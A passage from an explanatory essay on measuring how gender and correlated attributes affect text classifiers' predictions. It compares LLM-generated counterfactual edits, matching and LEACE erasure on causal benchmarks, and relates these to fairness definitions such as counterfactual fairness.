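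The results of matching on the same concept values are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. This method compares a woman with a man who has the same education, experience and certificates, allowing one mismatch if there is no perfect match. It therefore holds the consequences of gender almost entirely fixed, yet its error was smaller than Gemini's on all three datasets.

The researchers tried four prompts on the job applications, which comes close to a direct test. The prompt that told Gemini to keep all other aspects unchanged had an error of 0.59. The one that listed the other concepts and allowed linked ones to change had an error of 0.54. The remaining two scored 0.55 and 0.57. Letting the consequences change therefore seems to help, but only a little. (Toker and colleagues write that the prompt naming both mediators and confounders performed best, and they used it everywhere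 else. In their own results it is the one that scored 0.57.)

Wording may matter more, because the reference effect includes the classifier's response to GPT-4o's new sentences. In one published pair of medical posts, the only listed change is the removal of slight weakness. The new version drops the complaint about tiredness, but it also adds that the patient struggles to keep up with the "youthful energy" of a niece and nephew, which could suggest weakness. Deleting only the complaint would have followed the instruction more closely, but it would not have reproduced the reference effect.

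Matching also compares texts with different wording, all of it by GPT-4o. Matching can't predict which way a new sentence will shift the classifier's output, but it may get the size of the shift about right. The classifiers trained on LIBERTy also learned from GPT-4o's texts, and may respond differently to passages by Gemini. If this explains the reversal, the reversal is weak evidence about whether correlates should vary. One could measure the response to wording by having GPT-4o rewrite texts without changing any concept.

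Toker and colleagues also mention that the CEBaB reviews are short and simple. LIBERTy's texts average more than 300 words, so an editor can more easily miss a passage that needs changing. But length alone doesn't predict the errors within LIBERTy, since Gemini did best on the nurse interviews, which are the longest texts. Interviews may be easier to edit because they usually give each concept its own question and answer.

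The best-performing method uses an encoder trained to predict the label. Such an encoder tends to put texts with the same label close together, so the nearest text about a man should get a similar prediction to the original text about a woman, which would make the estimated effect too small. Yet the method's error was only 0.11 for DeBERTa on the nurse interviews, where changing the gender moves the three probabilities by a total of 1.19 on average. Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoder finds more meaningful neighbours, but that does not explain how it avoids this bias. Researchers should check the result before using 0.34 as a standard for other methods.

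The reversal thus comes from comparing two benchmarks with different reference effects, and it is not evidence about those effects. The results from the medical posts and the prompts point mainly to estimation error and differences in wording.

### Erasing one symptom from a medical post

Toker and colleagues also tested LEACE, which had an average error of 0.65. They applied it only to the medical posts and the three classifiers they had trained, so its score isn't comparable with the averages over all datasets and classifiers. The next table compares the methods on the same posts and classifiers. The LEACE figure for T5 is calculated from the published averages.

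| Method | DeBERTa-v3 | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with an encoder trained on the task | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Matching on the same concept values | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| LEACE | 0.62 | about 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

LEACE did only slightly worse than Gemini here, and all of the difference comes from Qwen. On T5, LEACE did better than Gemini and about as well as matching on concept values.

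Part of LEACE's error could arise because migraine makes both dizziness and sensitivity to light more likely. If the noise figures in the published equations are standard deviations, about 69% of dizzy patients are sensitive to light, compared with 37% of the others. To make dizziness unpredictable, LEACE has to remove some of the information about sensitivity to light in the hidden states, whereas the reference effect changes only the dizziness. On this interpretation, which Toker and colleagues do not propose, LEACE's estimate would differ from the reference effect even if both were exact.

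For DeBERTa, the three most important symptoms by the reference effects are sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. The top three by LEACE are dizziness, sensitivity to light and headache, the symptoms whose probability migraine raises most. LEACE leaves out facial pain, which only sinusitis makes more likely.

Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on this dataset because they interpret erasing a symptom as meaning the patient doesn't have it. But LEACE also moves the vectors of posts without the symptom, so even a perfect erasure would differ from removing the symptom.

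The implementation makes it impossible to tell how much either of these contributes. Toker and colleagues say they fitted LEACE to the hidden states in each classifier's last layer but applied it to the word vectors at the start. Those vectors have different averages and covariances, so LEACE's guarantee no longer holds. The edit may remove something unrelated to the symptom, which alone could produce a large error.

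A fairer test would fit and apply LEACE at the same layer, and fit it separately to the posts for each disease. In the causal model, dizziness and sensitivity to light are independent among migraine patients, so erasing one would no longer require removing information about the other. If the error then fell well below that of a single LEACE fit to all the diseases at that layer, the shared cause would be responsible for the difference.

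## Which correlated attributes should count, and for what question

An auditor can let some correlated attributes change with gender and hold the others fixed. She needs a reason for each choice, and that reason will depend on the attribute's causal role and the audit's purpose.

### Sorting attributes by causal role

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues build these choices into the prompt for a language model that edits texts. Starting from a causal graph, they name the concept to change and list the confounders, which the model must leave alone. They can also list the mediators and note that the change might affect them. To measure only the direct effect, an auditor adds the mediators to the attributes the model must leave alone.

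An attribute's role depends on which concept changes. In the graph that Toker and colleagues use for job applications, where all of gender's influence runs through education, an editor who wants a total effect would sort the attributes like this:

| Attribute | If education changes | If gender changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | shared cause, hold fixed | the concept itself |
| Race and age | shared causes, hold fixed | not effects of gender, hold fixed |
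| Education | the concept itself | mediator, let it respond |
| Experience, status, volunteering, certificates | mediators, let them respond | mediators, let them respond |

Whether an editor should hold education fixed depends on which attribute she is changing. She should let education change in response if she is changing the applicant's gender, but hold it fixed if she is changing the certificates, because education is one of the causes of the certificates.

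Gat and colleagues also warn against holding fixed an attribute that several others jointly determine, such as the star rating of a restaurant review. An editor who has to improve the service but keep the rating at three stars must make something else in the review worse.

They tested their prompts on CEBaB, where the causal graph has no arrows between food, service, ambiance and noise. The four opinions correlate only because they share causes (a badly run restaurant might have slow service and cold food). An editor who changes the service opinion therefore holds the other three fixed whether she wants the direct effect or the total effect. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.32 with instructions alone and 0.30 with three example edits, compared with 0.66 for picking a random review with the right value. These figures show that a language model can change one opinion and leave the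 others alone, but not whether it can work out how a mediator should respond, because none of the opinions is a mediator for another.

In the same paper, Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if it ranks concept changes by their true causal effects. They prove that a method that uses only observed texts, outputs and concept values will get the order wrong in some cases, because an unobserved shared cause can reverse the true order without changing the data. Methods that use approximate counterfactual texts get the order right on average if their errors average zero.

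That condition fails if the edits hold a mediator fixed and the auditor wants the total effect. For the classifier with $a=1$ and $b=2$, swapping pronouns gives an estimate of 1, while the total effect is 2.2 if gender influences specialism. The error is −1.2 on average, and using more pairs of texts won't reduce it. If another concept has an effect of 1.5 and no mediators, a ranking based on the edits will put it above gender, even though gender has the larger total effect.

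### Four prompts for the same edit

The four prompts Toker and colleagues gave Gemini for the job applications extend this approach. The table shows each prompt's error and order-faithfulness score, both averaged over the three classifiers the researchers trained. To calculate the score, they take two concept changes to the same text and check, for each label, whether the method correctly identifies which change raises that label's probability more. Guessing would be right about half the time.

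| Prompt | Instruction, as the researchers describe it | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | change the concept | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | change the concept, fix all the others | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | change the concept, fix its direct causes | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | change the concept, fix confounders, name the mediators without fixing them | 0.57 | 0.54 |

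The Mediators and Confounders prompt best matches the definition of a total effect, but the Fix All prompt did better on both measures. Fix All also had a lower error for each of the three classifiers, and for Qwen-2.5, Mediators and Confounders had the highest error of the four prompts.

These differences are small, and the prompts' names only loosely match their wording. The Fix All prompt, for example, let linked concepts change. So the results don't show that holding mediators fixed is the better way to estimate a total effect, but they are still evidence against the claim that naming the causal roles is enough.

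Naming the attributes that may respond isn't enough, plausibly because the prompt doesn't specify how much they should change. Gemini has no access to the equations behind these texts, so it has to estimate the changes, and a wrong estimate can take the text further from the reference than leaving the degree alone would. One could test this explanation by calculating the mediators' new values from the equations and putting them in the prompt. Any remaining error would then have to come from the wording or from values that Gemini failed to express.

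An auditor of a real classifier has no such equations to put in the prompt. If she asks a language model to let the mediators change with gender, the measured effect will depend partly on that model's assumptions about men's and women's careers. Holding the mediators fixed avoids this, but leaves out any effect gender has through them.

### Reporting two effects together

An auditor can report two effects instead of choosing one, and say which she would like to be large. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023) does this for language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A later version is *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (2024).

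The two sentences in each example differ in a single word or phrase. "There's a cat on the pc" implies "There's a cat on the machine", because every PC is a machine. Negation reverses the direction of the implication, so "I do not have any sugar" implies "I do not have any brown sugar". Whether one sentence implies the other depends only on which term is more general and whether the surrounding sentence reverses the direction.

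The researchers replaced the pair of terms in two ways. Some replacements change the right answer, such as replacing "pc" and "machine" with "tree" and "fruit tree", since a cat on a tree need not be on a fruit tree. The total effect is the share of these replacements that change the model's prediction, and it should be close to 1. Other replacements keep the relation between the terms. For example, "There are no students yet" implies "There are no first-year students yet", and the inference is still valid with "people" and "women". The direct effect of the wording is the share of these replacements that change the prediction, and it should be close to 0.

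For a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, the total effect was 0.613 and the direct effect was 0.343. After further training on HELP, a dataset designed for this kind of reasoning, the total effect rose to 0.754 and the direct effect fell to 0.276, both of which were improvements. But the model's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 94% to 67%.

It helps to measure both effects, because the direct effect alone would make a smaller BERT model look as good as RoBERTa before the extra training. Their direct effects were almost the same (BERT's was 0.341), but BERT's total effect was only 0.350. BERT changed its prediction about as often when the right answer stayed the same as when the right answer changed.

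The total and direct effects together still don't show whether the model's answers are right. There are only two possible answers, so if the right answer and the prediction both change, the model was either right both times or wrong both times. A model that was always wrong would have a perfect total effect of 1. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect also doesn't give the influence of the relation between the terms, because the total effect covers only replacements that change the right answer.

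For the biographies, the corresponding report would give the total effect of gender next to the effect with specialism held fixed. Subtracting the second from the first gives the part due to careers in the original small model, but this doesn't work in the version where female pronouns and patient support together add $c$ extra points. With $a=c=1$ and $b=2$, the total effect is 3 if gender influences specialism. The effect of the pronouns alone is 1.2 if the biographies have the men's mix of specialisms and 1.8 if they have the women's. Careers therefore account for either 1.8 or 1.2 of the 3 points, and nothing about the classifier makes either split more correct.

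The auditor can rely on logic to determine which influence of the words is wanted, but nothing similar determines whether a recruiting firm should want gender to influence predictions through specialism.

### Counting everything that gender causes

One answer comes from research on fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Let $A$ be the protected attribute, such as race or gender. Let $p_{a'}(y)$ be the probability, given what is known about a person, that they would receive the prediction $y$ if someone set $A$ to $a'$. For a person whose actual value is $a$, the definition requires

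$$p_{a'}(y) = p_a(y)$$

for every prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$. These probabilities come from structural counterfactuals, so whatever depends on $A$ may change with it. The definition therefore demands that the total effect be zero for each individual and not only on average. The simplest way to achieve this is to base predictions only on things that $A$ does not cause.

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car's redness is $R = A + U$, where $A$ is 1 for that race and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is aggressiveness. One insurer sets its price at $R$ without asking about race, and another sets it at $R - A$. The table shows the prices for a driver with $A=1$ and $U=2$.

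| Price | Actual driver | Other race, redness recomputed | Other race, same car |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| $R - A$ | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The insurer that ignores race charges this driver one unit more because of the driver's race. The other insurer uses race to work out how aggressive the driver is, and satisfies the definition. An audit that changed only the race on the form would give the opposite result, because only the second insurer's price would change.

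*The Fairness Field Guide (2022)* paraphrases Kusner and colleagues' definition as requiring the same outcome if the protected attribute had been different "and all other attributes been equal". This describes the last column of the table. The original definition holds constant only what the protected attribute does not cause. The paraphrase therefore replaces a total effect with an isolated one, which reverses the verdict on both insurers.

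Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that an algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. If they are right, removing the total effect for every individual also removes the natural effect. A 2024 paper rejects this equivalence in its title, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

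On the two websites, gender does not cause patient support, so a classifier with $a=0$ and $b=2$ is counterfactually fair, but women still score 1.2 points higher on average. The equivalence can therefore hold only if the protected attribute shares no cause with the attributes that the classifier uses.

When something else influences a protected attribute, Kusner and colleagues would normally expect that cause to be protected too. For example, if a person's race is protected, their mother's race should be as well. By this rule the website would also be protected, and the classifier would fail the test. But the rule suits family history better than it suits a website that affects only whose biographies someone collected.

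### Excusing some mediators

Counting everything that gender causes is a demanding standard for an occupation classifier. If gender influences specialism, the classifier may hardly be able to use what people do at work, which is the best evidence of their occupation. Kusner and colleagues accept that it is sometimes desirable to allow certain effects of the protected attribute, and mention path-specific versions of their definition that would do so. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) lists related criteria, including "no unresolved discrimination", which allows a protected attribute to influence predictions only through attributes that somebody has judged acceptable.

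Suppose a classifier for "nurse" adds 0.2 points for female pronouns, 2 for patient support and 1 if the subject describes herself as compassionate. Suppose also that gender causes both of the other attributes, with differences in frequency of 0.6 for patient support and 0.3 for "compassionate". The total effect is then

$$0.2 + 2\times0.6 + 1\times0.3 = 1.7.$$

If the firm allows the classifier to use patient support because it describes the job, the remaining effect is 0.5. If the firm also allows the self-description, the remaining effect is 0.2. The choice between 1.7, 0.5 and 0.2 depends on what the firm thinks a classifier may fairly use, and measuring the classifier can't settle that.

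Excusing a mediator can also excuse the prejudice that affected it. Kusner and colleagues describe a bank that predicts whether its clients will default on a loan. Clients without a job are more likely to default, and employment depends on both their qualifications and employers' prejudice. If the bank excuses employment because it is relevant to repayment, it also excuses that prejudice. Nancy Lee's specialism raises the same problem if some hospital departments would not hire women. A more precise rule would let the prediction depend on her qualifications and interests, but not on the part of her career that those departments decided. That rule is hard to apply to biographies because they rarely include the reason someone ended up in a specialism.

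### Whether anyone can vary gender and hold the rest fixed

All these definitions need a graph that shows gender and specialism as separate variables. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that such graphs misdescribe social categories. In their view, many attributes shown as effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social category. If a society treats women as suited to caring work, for instance, that treatment is part of what it is to be a woman there. We then can't change a person's gender while holding that treatment fixed, just as we can't separate the effect of being king from the effect of a king's powers and privileges.

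In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers can't assign a person a different race in an experiment, but they can vary some of these elements, and should say which ones they varied.

This approach suits text classifiers because a classifier receives only text. An auditor can defend the result of a pronoun swap without a theory of gender, as long as she doesn't call it the effect of gender. This narrower claim doesn't cover the effects of other attributes that change with gender.

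Supporters of counterfactual fairness can answer part of the criticism, because their definition lets a person's career change with their gender rather than requiring everything else to stay fixed. But they still have to separate what gender is from what it causes, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to that separation. Their objection has less force against Toker and colleagues' benchmark, where gender is a number in a program and equations define what depends on it. The objection regains its force if someone treats the benchmark's results as facts about real applicants.

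*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that one first has to decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes a world close to the actual one. Nancy Lee's male counterpart could be a man with her exact career, or a man with her talents and a typical male career. A causal graph settles the choice only for people who accept the graph.

The disagreement is less damaging if the auditor reports the parts separately. In the small model, she can give the effect of the pronouns, $a$, the effect of mentioning patient support, $b$, and the difference in how often men's and women's texts mention it, 0.6. Readers can then accept the same measurements and combine them if they regard caring work as part of gender, or keep them apart if they regard it as a separate fact about a person's career. With real biographies, she can do this for a handful of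 attributes, but not for everything that differs between men's and women's texts.

### Matching the effect to the question

The recruiting firm's original question, how much gender matters to the prediction, covers at least four more specific ones.

| Question | Effect to measure | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier react to gender cues? | isolated effect | the edit changes only the cues |
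| Would a realistic person of the other gender get a different prediction? | total effect | a causal graph, its equations and a view on which mediators count |
| Do predictions differ between men and women? | natural effect | the sample resembles the biographies the firm will receive |
| Does the classifier use a particular internal encoding of gender? | change in output when only that encoding changes | the edit leaves the other encodings alone and gives the later layers a vector they can process normally |

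If the firm wants to know about gender cues, it is probably considering removing them. The isolated effect predicts what would happen if it did. If the firm relied on the natural effect instead, it might delete pronouns that the classifier never used.

A rejected applicant is likely to ask the question about a realistic person. A pronoun swap may show no change, but the auditor should not tell her that a man would have had the same result, because he might have had a different degree or specialism. The natural effect can mislead her in the other direction. If the gap comes from the two websites, women's and men's average scores differ even though changing any one person's gender would not change their score. Since the total effect for one person depends on equations that nobody can check directly, the auditor should give her a range of answers and the assumptions behind each.

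The firm can find out whether predictions differ between groups by comparing averages, without a causal graph. A total effect of zero would not rule out a difference, because a shared cause can still produce an unequal shortlist. The firm still has to decide whom to compare. If more women than men in the collection are nurses, even a perfect classifier will predict "nurse" more often for women. If the firm is worried about mistakes, it should compare predictions for men and women who really are nurses. Kusner and colleagues call equal accuracy in this comparison "equality of opportunity" and point out that it depends on the labels. In their example of predicting crime, the labels record arrests, which are more frequent where there are more police, so equal accuracy would leave that bias in place. Occupations that people state in their own biographies are safer labels than a firm's past hiring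 decisions.

The question about an internal encoding is mainly useful to engineers who want to repair a classifier. Finding the encoding is not enough, since, as Gat and colleagues stress, a model can encode many features that it doesn't use. A classifier can also use an encoding of gender without reacting to gender. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers, $h_1 = Z$ and $h_2 = W + 0.5Z$, so that female pronouns raise both. If the last layer computes

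$$f = -h_1 + 2h_2 = -Z + 2W + Z = 2W,$$

the pronouns cancel out. Swapping them changes no one's score. Raising $h_1$ by 1 and leaving $h_2$ alone lowers the score by 1 point, so the classifier does use this encoding. Complete linear erasure of gender would remove a gap of 1.2 points, which comes entirely from patient support.

An engineer who took the result for $h_1$ as proof of a bias against women might try to remove it by setting $h_1$ to the same value for everyone. The score would then be $2W + Z$ plus a constant, and the classifier would give a woman 1 point more than a man with an otherwise identical biography.
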